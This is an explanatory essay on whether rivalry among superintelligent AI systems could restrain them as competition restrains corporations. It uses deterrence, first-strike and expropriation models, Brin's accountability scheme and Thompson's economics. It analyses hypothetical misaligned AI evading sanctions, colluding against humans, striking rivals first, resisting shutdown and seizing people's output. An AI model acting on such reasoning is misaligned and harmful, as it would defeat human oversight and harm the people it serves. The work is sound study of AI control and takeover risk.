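# Whether competition among superintelligent agents can restrain them as it restrains corporations

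## How rivals restrain corporations and governments

Competition is one of the main things that keep powerful organisations from harming the people around them. A company that cheats its customers can lose them to another seller, and a government that abuses its citizens can lose an election. Both usually foresee this and so behave better than they otherwise might. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect competition to similarly restrain a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans and human organisations at nearly every cognitive task. Others expect such a system to escape that restraint. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) repeats the description of a superintelligence by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which very many AI models use computers, work for weeks without supervision and cooperate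 with one another.

A large company would sometimes gain from a serious crime, such as having a competitor's chief executive killed. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, points out that even if such a killing succeeded, the people who had taken the greatest legal risks would not get all the benefit. They would also have to contend with police, prosecutors, the press and probably some of their own staff. The dispute is over whether a superintelligence in the same position would have similar reasons to hold back.

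A few terms recur in that dispute. An agent's optimisation power is its ability to achieve its goals across many situations and against opposition. Push-back is the penalty that rivals, customers, courts, voters or staff impose in response to a harmful act. A balance of power exists when no agent can defeat all the others, so each must take their response into account. A multipolar world has several agents of comparable power, while a singleton is a single decision-making body that no rival can oppose. An agent has a decisive strategic advantage when it is far enough ahead that it could overpower all the others. An AI system is aligned if it has the goals its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it doesn't.

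Corporations live in a strongly multipolar world. According to Arbital, each is surrounded by other corporations of equal size, larger alliances of corporations, governments, an opinionated public and trade partners it cannot do without. All of these are made up of people who think as fast as the company's own people and are at least as clever.

### The channels of restraint

Rivals restrain a corporation by giving its customers somewhere else to go. After the messaging service WhatsApp announced new terms on data sharing in January 2021, millions of people downloaded the competing services Signal and Telegram, and WhatsApp delayed the change by three months. Exit, the ability to leave one provider or ruler for another, also restrains governments. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because so many of its citizens were leaving.

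Being able to leave helps people little unless a competitor offers them an alternative. Competitors can offer better terms than a firm that treats its customers badly. In 2013, T-Mobile US dropped the two-year contracts that tied American mobile customers to their carriers, and the larger carriers later followed. Competitors can also expose a firm's misconduct. Netscape, whose web browser competed with Microsoft's, complained to the US Justice Department about Microsoft in 1996, and the department brought its antitrust case against the company two years later.

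Competitors may also stop competing. In the discussion that followed *Emergences*, a talk by the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019), the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that when two firms share a niche, a much bigger one may try to destroy or absorb the smaller, and that otherwise the two may cooperate against the consumer. Rivals collude when they cooperate at the expense of the people their competition would have protected. How well competition disciplines firms and politicians in practice is an empirical question with its own literature.

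Courts and regulators also impose penalties that a market would not. After fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in a US court in 2017 and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. One of its managers was sentenced to seven years in prison. But penalties do not always deter corporations. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, observes that some corporations lobby to change the law or treat fines as a business expense, and that the largest keep their headquarters where governments are friendly to them.

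Governments are harder to restrain by law than corporations, because governments write the law. This is the main worry of the physicist Antony Garrett Lisi in *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* (2015), an essay for the website Edge. He expects superintelligent machines in corporations to play by the rules of a capitalist society, but thinks a superintelligence at the head of a government would be much more hazardous. Voters can ordinarily check a government by removing it. Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties in India in 1975 and jailed its opponents, but she lost the election she called in 1977. Voters reach corporations only indirectly, through the governments they elect. Hillis argues that corporations have become better than individuals at influencing those governments, because they can follow the details of every bill and no single citizen can.

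Staff can refuse an order or report it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on software for analysing military drone footage, some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Staff have this power because a company can act only through people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, argues that the analogy between corporations and AI fails partly because corporations are made up of humans and their decisions can ultimately be traced to particular people. Even tobacco companies, as Arbital notes, employ only humans, who would balk at a plan that ended in their own deaths.

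The checks inside a company do not always favour the public. Kuipers takes Apple's dismissal of its founder Steve Jobs in 1985 as proof that a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. He argues that the checks and balances among a company's parts mostly stop individuals from changing its priorities. This protects shareholders from a reckless founder, but it can also stop a conscientious founder from reforming a harmful business. Kuipers also imagines a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders, and so nobody inside who could refuse to go along with its decisions.

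### Push-back that happens and push-back that agents expect

In most of these cases somebody did respond, but the expectation of a response very likely accounts for most of the restraint. A company's lawyers strike out plans that no court will ever hear about, and a minister drops a proposal after looking at the polls. Expected push-back works before any harm occurs, whereas a fine or a lost election comes afterwards, and the would-be responders don't have to act at the time. One conviction can also deter every other firm that reads about it. Nobody can count the acts that expected push-back prevents, and an industry without prosecutions may be law-abiding or may simply lack enforcement.

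A small game in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) shows how a penalty can deter theft without anyone applying it. A misaligned superintelligence wants zinc, which it can get from humans by trade or theft. If it steals, the humans can do nothing, or they can take a loss to recover the zinc and punish the thief. The paper assumes the punishment is harsh enough that the superintelligence would rather trade than be punished. Its choice then depends on whether the humans would carry out the punishment, which they will if they lose less by doing so than by letting the theft stand.

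If an unpunished theft would do humans 50 units of harm and punishing it would do them 20, they would punish it. The superintelligence can work this out in advance, so it trades instead of stealing, and no punishment is needed. If punishing the theft would do them 80 units of harm, they would lose more by punishing it than by putting up with it, so the threat isn't credible, however severe the punishment. Regulators are in the same position when a bank is so large that closing it would hurt the economy more than its misconduct did.

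The paper concludes that, in the credible case, even a misaligned superintelligence will follow the law. But it assumes the system is "not so strong that it can evade or avoid sanction". People who fear superintelligence doubt that assumption, so the game is better evidence for how deterrence works than for whether it would apply to a superintelligence.

### The deterrence condition

Real push-back sometimes fails even when people are willing to attempt it, and a simple inequality takes account of this. Suppose that an agent gains G from a harmful act if push-back fails or never comes, and loses L if push-back succeeds, which the agent expects with probability p. Holding back brings neither gain nor loss. On average the act then brings in (1 − p)G and costs pL, so an agent that cares only about the average holds back when

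pL > (1 − p)G.

Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) > G, and dividing by G + L gives the threshold:

p > G / (G + L).

If G = 100 and L = 400, the threshold is 100/500, or 0.2, where the expected gain and the expected loss are both 80. The agent goes ahead at p = 0.1, because the act is worth 90 − 40 = 50 on average, but not at p = 0.3, where it is worth 70 − 120 = −50. An agent with four times as much to lose as to gain is therefore deterred even if push-back fails nearly four times in five. This is why fairly unreliable courts and voters who pay only some attention can still restrain powerful organisations. If L is only 20, the threshold rises to 0.83, so push-back has to succeed more than five times in six to deter the agent, which is why small fines often fail to change what firms do.

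The p in the condition is the agent's own estimate, so an overconfident company may act where a better-informed one would hold back. The gains and losses that count are also the decision-maker's own. Suppose a crime would bring a firm 100 but bring the manager who orders it a bonus of only 2, and prison would be a loss of 50 to the manager in the same units. The manager's threshold is 2/52, a little under 4 per cent. This arithmetic underlies Arbital's observation that much of the pressure on corporations falls on directors and managers personally. An AI system that made the decision and kept all of the gain would have no such gap between its own stake and the organisation's.

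Much of L usually comes in the future, as lost business or lost trust. How much these losses matter to an agent today depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a gain next period relative to the same gain now. If a firm would lose 40 a year forever, starting immediately, and its discount factor is 0.9, the loss is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400 today, the figure in the example. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same lost business is worth only 80 and the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.56, so a less patient firm is harder to deter.

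Doubling p deters the agent more than doubling L, because a higher p also reduces the expected gain. At p = 0.1, the act is worth 50. Doubling the loss to 800 lowers its value to 90 − 80 = 10, so the agent still goes ahead. Doubling the probability to 0.2 instead lowers it to zero. Research on human offenders points the same way. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a criminological study of AI models, cites a 2013 review by Daniel Nagin for the finding that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the sanction.

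Several weak channels can together provide adequate restraint. If customers, competitors, courts, voters and staff each have a 5 per cent chance of stopping an act, and any one of them is enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, just above the threshold of 20 per cent. This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. In the worst case they all fail on the same occasions, and the chance falls back to 5 per cent. The corresponding danger among AI systems is correlated failure, in which several systems go wrong together because of a shared cause, such as a training method.

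Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government tacitly assume that those who check power and those who hold it have roughly comparable mental ability. He adopts a division of accountability into transparency (others can see what an institution does and why), answerability (somebody can make it justify itself) and sanctionability (bad performance has consequences). In the inequality, a lack of transparency or answerability lowers p, and a lack of sanctions lowers L. Rost argues that checks which work independently on central banks and constitutional courts would begin to degrade together under a superintelligence, because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight.

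It is also unclear whether an AI system would have an L. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them, and loss of reputation may not deter them either. Designing them to value these things could backfire, because an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist a shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, which usually raises the worry that AI systems will try to acquire them, but the paper argues that this need also gives others something to take away. This seems right, but it supplies only L, and p still depends on whether anyone is able to take the resources.

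Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, includes such calculations in a broader account of AI power-seeking. He considers it a serious concern when a system can plan strategically, has aims that reach far into the future, and faces incentives that make seeking power its best choice. He expects planning ability and long-range aims to emerge by default. The incentives depend on how easy a takeover would be and how well human controls work, so they are the part that rivals and regulators could still change.

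### Where the comparison came from

The idea that corporations are already a kind of artificial intelligence is older than current AI systems. Kuipers, an AI researcher, thought a robot takeover very unlikely and argued that people had overlooked the artificial creatures already among them. A leading textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Kuipers held that corporations meet this definition because they have goals, make plans and use resources to carry them out. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reached the same conclusion by imagining an AI with humans as its components.

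In a December 2017 talk, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs", the best-known phrase for the idea. Boing Boing (2017) reported this view and added that the writer Ted Chiang shares it. In the passage that Equitable Growth quotes, Stross dates the development of artificial intelligence to sometime between 1553 and 1844, when the joint-stock company took shape. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) extends the label to markets and bureaucracies, and emphasizes how powerless people can be once caught up in them.

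Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the comparison. Hillis argues that corporations are the danger to worry about now. He says that while people worry about hypothetical machines, corporations and nation states already have goals that differ from those of their founders, owners, employees and customers. He wants people to learn to control these first and apply the lesson to AI later. The more reassuring conclusion is that a superintelligence need not be a catastrophe, because corporations are powerful and indifferent to human beings, yet they have made people richer and mostly obey the law. The Edge essay argues roughly this about superintelligent machines in business. Hillis had been milder in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), where he wrote that organisations serve people imperfectly but that humanity could not feed itself without them.

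Arbital rejects both morals. Using the comparison to call superintelligence harmless assumes that the two are alike in the respects that matter, and using it to call corporations the real danger changes the subject unless one has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. The objection is fair, but one can still ask what restrains corporations and check whether each restraint would apply to superintelligent agents. Hillis explains the failure of individuals to control corporations by Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems, which holds that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. On that reasoning, competitors and regulators might succeed where individuals fail, because they are organisations of similar complexity to the corporations they restrain.

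### In what sense a corporation is superintelligent

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, compares corporations with three types of superintelligence described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people, a collective superintelligence combines many minds, and a quality superintelligence has thoughts of a higher order than people's. Corporations come closest to the collective type, although Bostrom reserves that term for groups much more powerful than any that exist. Corporations far outperform individuals on work that managers can divide into pieces one person can handle, such as designing every part of a smartphone.

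Size helps much less on work that is hard to divide in this way. Arbital notes that if a company of Microsoft's size had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its strongest player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team that anyone on the internet could join. A rough calculation shows how each added person helps less. Suppose that the quality of one person's plan follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten independent plans then averages about 131, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165, so the last nine hundred people add only 15 points. Even this overstates the benefit of size, since colleagues tend to think alike and somebody at the top has to recognise the best plan. *The UFAI among us* adds that companies pass information down a hierarchy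 well but up it poorly.

Adding people does not make a company think faster. According to AISafety.info, no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. A company therefore plans anything harmful at human speed, which gives its competitors, regulators and staff time to notice and respond.

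## The case that superintelligent rivals would check one another

A superintelligence could plan and act much faster than a company, so human competitors, regulators and staff might notice misconduct only afterwards. Optimists answer that other AI systems would notice in time. The science-fiction writer David Brin makes this argument in his 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He expects that people will soon be unable to follow what AI systems do, and that only other AI systems will be quick enough to catch them cheating or lying. He therefore proposes making AI systems compete and rewarding them for exposing each other's misdeeds.

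Brin calls this reciprocal accountability and argues for it from history. He claims that the only method that has ever curbed powerful people is making them compete in markets, courts, science, democracy and sport under rules that limit cheating. Moral codes did worse, he says, because the powerful found ways round them, and he expects AI systems to get round built-in ethical codes too. In a blog post quoted by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with future technologies, he argues that competition works because everybody is deluded about something and nobody can cure this alone, but critics and competitors can force people to notice their mistakes.

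The scheme does not require any of the AI systems to be aligned. A system that wants the reward, or wants a competitor out of the way, has a reason to report a crime even if it cares nothing for the victims. Rewards also raise the bribe needed to keep each witness silent. Suppose a crime would bring an AI system 100 and each witness could earn 15 by reporting it. Bribing two witnesses costs at least 30, which still leaves a profit, but bribing seven costs at least 105, which is more than the crime would bring in. This assumes the witnesses prefer the reward to a share in some larger plot, so it does not rule out collusion.

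If AI systems do the checking, the checkers would also improve along with the systems they check, so the probability p that push-back succeeds need not fall as AI becomes more capable. This would answer Rost's worry about checks that all depend on human ability. In Shapira's *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, a 2026 podcast debate, the AI developer Craig Kaplan argues that networks of AI systems are safer because they can check each other's work faster than humans can think. He personally estimates that the risk of human extinction from AI is 10 per cent and that such networks could reduce it a thousandfold.

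Brin's historical examples rely on a referee backed by superior force, which his scheme lacks. Opposing lawyers expose the weak points in each other's cases, but a judge decides between them, backed by police whom neither lawyer could defeat. Markets similarly depend on courts. In a follow-up blog post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin agrees with a reader who wrote that competitive games need rules and referees, but in the WIRED essay he declines to design courts for superintelligent beings.

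### Giving each system a name

Rewards and penalties work only if they reach the right recipient. Brin thinks people usually imagine AI as the property of a few large companies or governments, as software that spreads copies of itself everywhere, or as a single all-powerful machine like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and argues that none allows real rivalry. Systems with the same owner would be unlikely to expose one another against the owner's wishes. Software that copies itself freely could delete the copy at fault and keep running, and an all-powerful machine has no rivals.

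Brin proposes that AI systems become separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name and a physical address. An identity code alone would not be enough, since a clever system could forge one. He also distrusts registration on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to be hard to alter, because its security rests on theories that AI systems may come to understand better than people do. He suggests instead that each system have a "Soul Kernel", a part that must stay in the memory of one particular computer, though most of the system's work could happen elsewhere. Before dealing with the system, a customer or rival would query that computer to confirm the system's identity, much as a car-hire firm checks a driving licence. Less capable systems would need a registered system to vouch for them.

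Brin relies on boycotts to enforce registration. People, companies and other AI systems would refuse to do business with any system that could not prove its identity. A system could lose its kernel through a court case or because the computer's owner disowned it. It would then have to find another trusted host or operate as an outlaw. Brin points out that a boycott can spread much faster than a parliament can legislate.

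According to the economist Avner Greif, Jewish traders around the eleventh-century Mediterranean kept their overseas agents honest without much help from a state, by refusing to hire anyone who had cheated a member of the group. Some historians dispute how much this mattered compared with the courts. The threat of a boycott worked on the agents because they needed work, and it would have far less effect on an AI system that could run its own factories and power stations.

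Registration would also not show that the agents are independent rivals, as Brin's scheme requires. A company could register a thousand copies of one model under separate names and addresses, all with the same training, goals and owner. Guy Huntington, an identity consultant whom Brin cites, considers a similar case in which copies serve a larger whole as ants serve a colony. Such copies might have no more reason to inform on one another than the departments of a single firm. Brin says he does not know whether his scheme will work, but he believes nothing else can.

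### From *Mind Children* to *Gaming the Future*

The Foresight Institute traces this way of thinking to *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. If they are descendants, people, like parents, have to work out how to raise individuals who will outgrow them and still get along with others. The institute adds that a superintelligence would probably be structured like an organisation of human-level AI systems, so knowing how to make good societies would help in designing one.

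The writer Michael Anissimov objected to Brin that an AI system need not care about being invited to join society. Humans care because their ancestors lived in groups for millions of years, but an AI system would have this motive only if somebody put it there. The Foresight Institute concedes this but argues that it matters little, because belonging to a civilisation is so advantageous that AI systems would have no other rational choice. That is plausible for a system that needs thousands of firms to supply its chips, electricity and repairs, but much less plausible for one that can supply them itself.

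The science writer Matt Ridley gave an ecological version of the argument in a speech in London in 2026. According to *Ridley*, the Rational Optimist Society's report of the speech, he expects many species of AI to hold one another in check, just as viruses and great white sharks threaten people but never take over the world. The weakness of the analogy is that humans more or less did take over. Their intelligence and cooperation let them drive many large animals to extinction and keep most of the rest in parks and farms. Brin instead compares generative AI to an invasive species spreading through an ecosystem with no defences against it.

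The most developed version of this older argument is *Gaming the Future* (2022), a book that Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller wrote for the Foresight Institute. According to a critical reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, they hope to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution among a variety of AI systems. The constitution gives the president, Congress and the courts separate powers. It also gives the people in each branch a personal interest in resisting the others, so it does not rely on politicians being virtuous. An AI system with property of its own would similarly have a reason to resist another system's attempt to seize everything.

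*Gaming the Future* argues for establishing property rights, secure electronic commerce and similar institutions early, so that later, more capable agents will find it better to join them than to replace them. Its test of a good outcome is whether all interactions are voluntary. The book argues for preventing even the best-intentioned singleton at all costs, because positions of great power attract people who want power. It also predicts that a world run for a single goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning.

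Bayesian Investor rejects the comparison with Soviet planning. A company whose staff all own shares has something close to a single goal, so its managers can leave more decisions to employees. The blog's larger worry is unequal bargaining power. Cats are remarkably good at getting people to feed them and take them to the vet, but they have no say in whether people neuter them, because people can coordinate with one another and cats can't take part. The blog also describes the difficulty of deciding which interactions are voluntary. A large enough population of AI systems would give off enough waste heat to harm living things, and it is unclear whether that would count as an involuntary interaction with everyone on Earth.

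Bayesian Investor discusses another way that having many AI systems might help. If each system's values approximated human values with its own random mistakes, the mistakes might cancel out. Suppose each system's error has a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the average of a hundred systems has an error of only about 1. If the correlation between any two systems' errors is 0.5, the error of the average is still about 7, and adding more systems hardly reduces it. Bayesian Investor considers it wildly optimistic to expect mostly uncorrelated mistakes, and systems trained on similar data by similar methods do seem likely to share many of them.

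### Wide access

Similar reasoning was part of the case for founding OpenAI, which began as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Its first co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, argued in an interview at the time that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. They expected that no small group would then have it to themselves, and that many AI systems would stop the occasional bad actor, much as the decent majority of people contain criminals.

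OpenAI moved away from openness within a few years. One of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to colleagues in January 2016 that it would make sense to share less as they came closer to building advanced AI. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. It offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, and when it released GPT-4 in 2023 it did not disclose the model's size or design. In 2025 it again published models that anyone could download, but it did not release its most capable ones this way.

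Wide use is the only part of the original argument that remains. Hundreds of millions of people can ask OpenAI's systems questions, but the company can change or withdraw those systems whenever it likes. A balance of power depends on the number of independent agents, and a million people using the same company's model do not add a million rivals to that model, though they may be better informed and more productive.

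The technologist Ramez Naam makes a broader case for wide access. His *Two AI futures to choose from* (2026) contrasts a singleton, whose safety depends on flawless design, with a plural world, whose safety comes from the abilities of billions of people and from systems that check one another. He notes that the first requires the most trustworthy developers to get there first. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and he says in *Plural AI* (2026), an interview with the publication Superalignment, that people from such backgrounds often fear the concentration of power more than its spread. Superalignment sums up his objection by calling a singleton an "uncorrectable monopoly", because nobody else would have the power to correct its goals if its makers got them slightly wrong.

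Naam also doubts that AI is naturally a monopoly. He worked at Microsoft for thirteen years, and Superalignment reports his view that language models don't hold customers as operating systems do. A business that changes its operating system may have to replace its programs and retrain its staff, whereas someone who dislikes one language model can usually type the same request into another. He considers several companies with closed models much safer than a single company, and thinks that downloadable models add further protection. Ease of switching disciplines developers, as it did in the market for mobile phones, but it would discipline a superintelligence only while the superintelligence needed customers.

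Naam's third argument is that defenders need broad access to capable AI systems. The owner of a website or a hospital network has to find its weaknesses before an attacker does, and a capable AI system makes this easier. Naam expects attacks on software to get worse in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools faster, but he expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. He observes that many attackers already trick closed commercial models into helping them, so keeping models closed does not prevent attackers from using them. He would also like developers to use each other's AI systems to check their own. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models.

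Naam compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI tried to control in 1501, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He concedes that he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Many of his opponents think a superintelligence would pose such a risk, so the two sides may disagree more about whether a dangerous model is coming than about what to do with one. Evidence of the danger could also arrive too late, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has let people download it.

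### Rivals that hide

Naam and Brin imagine rivals that know about one another. The investor Albert Wenger argues that rivals might restrain a superintelligence even if it had never detected them. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on his blog Continuations, he suggests that a superintelligence would expect others to oppose it, and perhaps destroy it, if it tried to dominate. It would therefore gather enough resources to pursue its aims but not enough to attract attention. The others need not be aligned for this to work, since a misaligned system may also want to remove a competitor.

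Wenger draws on nuclear deterrence and on Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which civilisations stay silent for fear that more advanced ones will destroy them. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that the other has weapons and that some would survive a surprise attack, whereas Liu's civilisations hide because others destroy whatever they find. If AI systems behaved like those civilisations, the fear that restrained them would also give them a reason to strike first.

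A small model shows when each motive wins. Suppose that two equally strong AI systems have found one another, and that each cares only about its own survival, which is worth 1, while destruction is worth 0. A first strike succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, the victim destroys the attacker. Even a successful attacker gives itself away, and third parties then destroy it with probability d. Striking is therefore worth s(1 − d). A system that waits faces a strike with probability q, so waiting is worth 1 − qs. Striking is better when

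s(1 − d) > 1 − qs, or q > 1/s − 1 + d.

If strikes succeed nine times in ten and third parties retaliate three times in ten, the threshold for q is about 0.41. A system will strike if it thinks its rival is more likely than that to attack, and wait otherwise. Wenger hopes for "rather stable equilibria", but peace and mutual attack are both stable here, because each system's fear depends on what it expects the other to fear. Without third parties, the threshold drops to 0.11, and a slight suspicion is enough to start a fight.

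The model also partly supports the optimists. If a first strike succeeds no more than half the time, the threshold is at least 1 and striking is never worthwhile. An AI system with hidden copies in many places would be hard to destroy in one strike, so first strikes between such systems might well be unreliable. But Brin wants to eliminate such systems. Keeping a system's kernel in one known computer makes the system easier to hold to account but also easier to attack. A hidden superintelligence also could not report another's crimes without revealing itself, so people would benefit from its restraint but could not count on it as a witness.

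### What the view requires

Rivals can restrain one another only if they are similarly strong, have separate interests, can observe one another, and live under enforceable rules.

How evenly matched the systems must be to deter an attack depends on what each already has. Suppose a system holds a share h of the world's resources and would win a war against all its rivals with probability a. It would gain everything by winning and lose everything if beaten. If it cares only about its average outcome, it attacks when a is greater than h. With ten equal systems, a and h are both 0.1, so attacking brings no advantage. If war would also destroy a fifth of the resources, attacking is worth 0.08, less than the 0.1 the system already holds, and becomes worthwhile only when a exceeds 0.125. Small inequalities in strength therefore don't give a system reason to attack. But if a system's chance of winning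 rose to 0.3 before its holdings had grown, attacking would be worth 0.24 and the system would gain by it. In the 1990s, the political scientist Robert Powell found something similar for states, with war least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power.

To keep AI systems close in strength, Brin proposes letting those that grow larger and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, which could then compete fairly. He admits that this part "could be tricky" and that some systems will try to cheat. The system that most needed splitting would also be best able to refuse.

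Two AI systems, even with different owners, are rivals only if one loses when the other breaks the rules, or gains by exposing the violation. Competition between companies gives their AI systems a reason to oppose one another as long as the systems care about the companies' success. If the systems develop their own goals, that competition may no longer give them any such reason.

If AI systems can observe each other, they are more likely to catch cheating, and each can be reassured that no rival is preparing an attack. But the same openness would help them make deals. Bayesian Investor describes how they might read each other's code and agree on shared goals, but notes that uncertainty about which code a system is really running might get in the way. The optimists' argument therefore requires that AI systems see enough of each other to detect cheating, but not enough to trust each other completely.

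Enforcement is the hardest of the four to provide. If one agent is strong enough to punish any of the others, it is close to being a singleton. If the rivals must share enforcement, each would prefer to leave it to the others. Suppose that a side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and that one system among ten is ten times as strong as each of the rest. The other nine together would defeat it with probability 9/19, or about 47 per cent, but if only two of them fought, the chance would fall to 2/12, or about 17 per cent.

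## The economic case that competition would limit what they take from people

Enforcement would matter less if an AI system lost income by mistreating people. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (revised June 2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that it usually would. He grants pessimists most of their assumptions. The system places no value on human welfare, always wants more resources, and in all but the first of his four cases is too strong for any government to punish. People fare worse in each successive case, but he argues that even a system too strong to punish would stop short of taking everything if it were patient enough. After the first case, people are protected by their ability to produce less or to produce elsewhere.

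In the first case, the zinc game, people deter theft by credibly threatening punishment. As penalties, Thompson suggests fines, limits on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond the system posted in advance. These penalties stop working once the system can evade them.

### Leaving for a rival

In the second case, several equally strong superintelligences each control a territory. People cannot resist the local superintelligence, but they can move part of their production to a rival's territory. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people choose among towns by moving, so towns must compete for them on taxes and services. Thompson calls his own version a "market for theft", because the superintelligences compete by stealing less.

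Suppose that people produce 100 each period. A system that steals everything gets S = 100 once. People then flee, and in each later period it gets only a small amount s from what they left behind. If it takes a moderate amount T each period instead, they stay. With a discount factor of δ, taking T forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

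T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If T = 30 and s = 10, the threshold for δ is 70/90, or about 0.78. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30/0.1 = 300 and stealing everything is worth 100 + 90 = 190, so the system restrains itself. At δ = 0.5, restraint is worth 60 and stealing everything is worth 110, so the system steals.

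The system never trades honestly in this case, because it can always take something without giving anything in return. How much it can take depends on its rivals. If the nearest rival takes 20 and moving leaves people worse off by the equivalent of 10 a period, the local system can take up to 30 before anyone gains by leaving. Thompson assumes that some rival will take less than everything, perhaps because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent.

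Collusion would remove most of this protection. If all the rivals agreed to take 60 and kept to it, the local system could take 70, and people would keep 30 instead of 70. But the local system would also have less reason to steal everything, since the threshold would fall to 30/90, or about 0.33. The model therefore gives more reason to expect that people would escape total confiscation than that they would live well.

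People must also be physically able to leave. A system strong enough to take all they own could presumably stop them at the border, as East Germany did. If it kept enough people to earn 25 a period after stealing everything, stealing would be worth 100 + 225 = 325 at δ = 0.9, more than restraint would be worth. Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007) points out that refusing to deal with a violent party works when the weak can move and the strong cannot, but fails in the reverse case. An AI system can probably copy itself to another continent much faster than a family can emigrate. The rival must also let people in, and a rival that wants zinc has little reason to admit small children or the very old.

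Competition can also make a system less patient. Its effective discount factor multiplies how much it values the future by its chance of still being in control. If it values next period's gains at 0.99 but has a 25 per cent chance each period of losing its territory to a rival, its effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74. This is below the 0.78 threshold, so it steals everything while it can. Rivals strong enough to shelter people may also be threatening enough to provoke the looting that people want to escape.

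### A monopolist's interest in its subjects

In the third case, people cannot leave, whether because they have nowhere to go, the systems have colluded, or one system is far stronger than the rest. Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles down to rule a territory will tax it instead of looting it, because he collects more in the long run if his subjects have a reason to work. The inequality is the same as before. The payoff from stealing still falls to s after the first period, this time because people who expect to lose everything produce little.

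A ruler's interest in future output limits the tax but doesn't make it low. Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and a tax at rate t reduces their output to 100(1 − t). The ruler then collects 100t(1 − t), which is greatest when t is one half. At that rate, people produce 50 and keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough for this, since a digital system with backup copies has no natural lifespan. He adds that it might even commit to limits, such as a fixed tax rate, so that people felt safe enough to invest. Some rulers have done this, but they usually had nobles or creditors who could make trouble if they broke their word. An unrivalled superintelligence would have only its interest in future output as a reason to keep a promise.

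He applies the same reasoning to enslavement, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, and would avoid torture because it lowers output. But on many eighteenth-century Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths outnumbered births, and owners who could buy new captives from slave traders often did so rather than improve conditions. Their interest in the plantation's output gave them little reason to keep any particular worker alive.

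### Payment in advance

In the last case the system has no long-term interest in people either. It meets them only once, perhaps because many AI systems have weak claims to the same goods, and it takes all the surplus it finds. In Thompson's account, people therefore produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if the system pays first.

Suppose the system could gain 100 by stealing a surplus, 50 by buying zinc, 40 by ignoring people and doing something else, and 5 by stealing the little they live on. When there is no surplus, stealing is its worst option. Paying in advance for zinc is worth 50 times the system's discount factor, because the zinc arrives later. The system therefore pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 40/50, or 0.8. A less patient system ignores people, who stay poor but keep what they have.

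The idea comes from Leeson's study of trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Armed caravans, usually of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villagers who had few guns and could not move away. According to Leeson, the villagers kept their stocks low and asked to be paid in advance, in goods such as alcohol and tobacco that they could use up before anyone took them back. Traders sometimes waited years for delivery. A caravan that had paid in advance also had a reason to protect the village from other caravans.

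This method worked for rubber, which stayed in the forest until somebody collected it, but it failed against traders who wanted slaves, because they could seize the villagers themselves. Leeson finds few mentions of such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a larger part of the trade, and many in the second half. Villages whose wealth was largely people and livestock charged visiting traders a tribute, which helped make up for what other traders stole.

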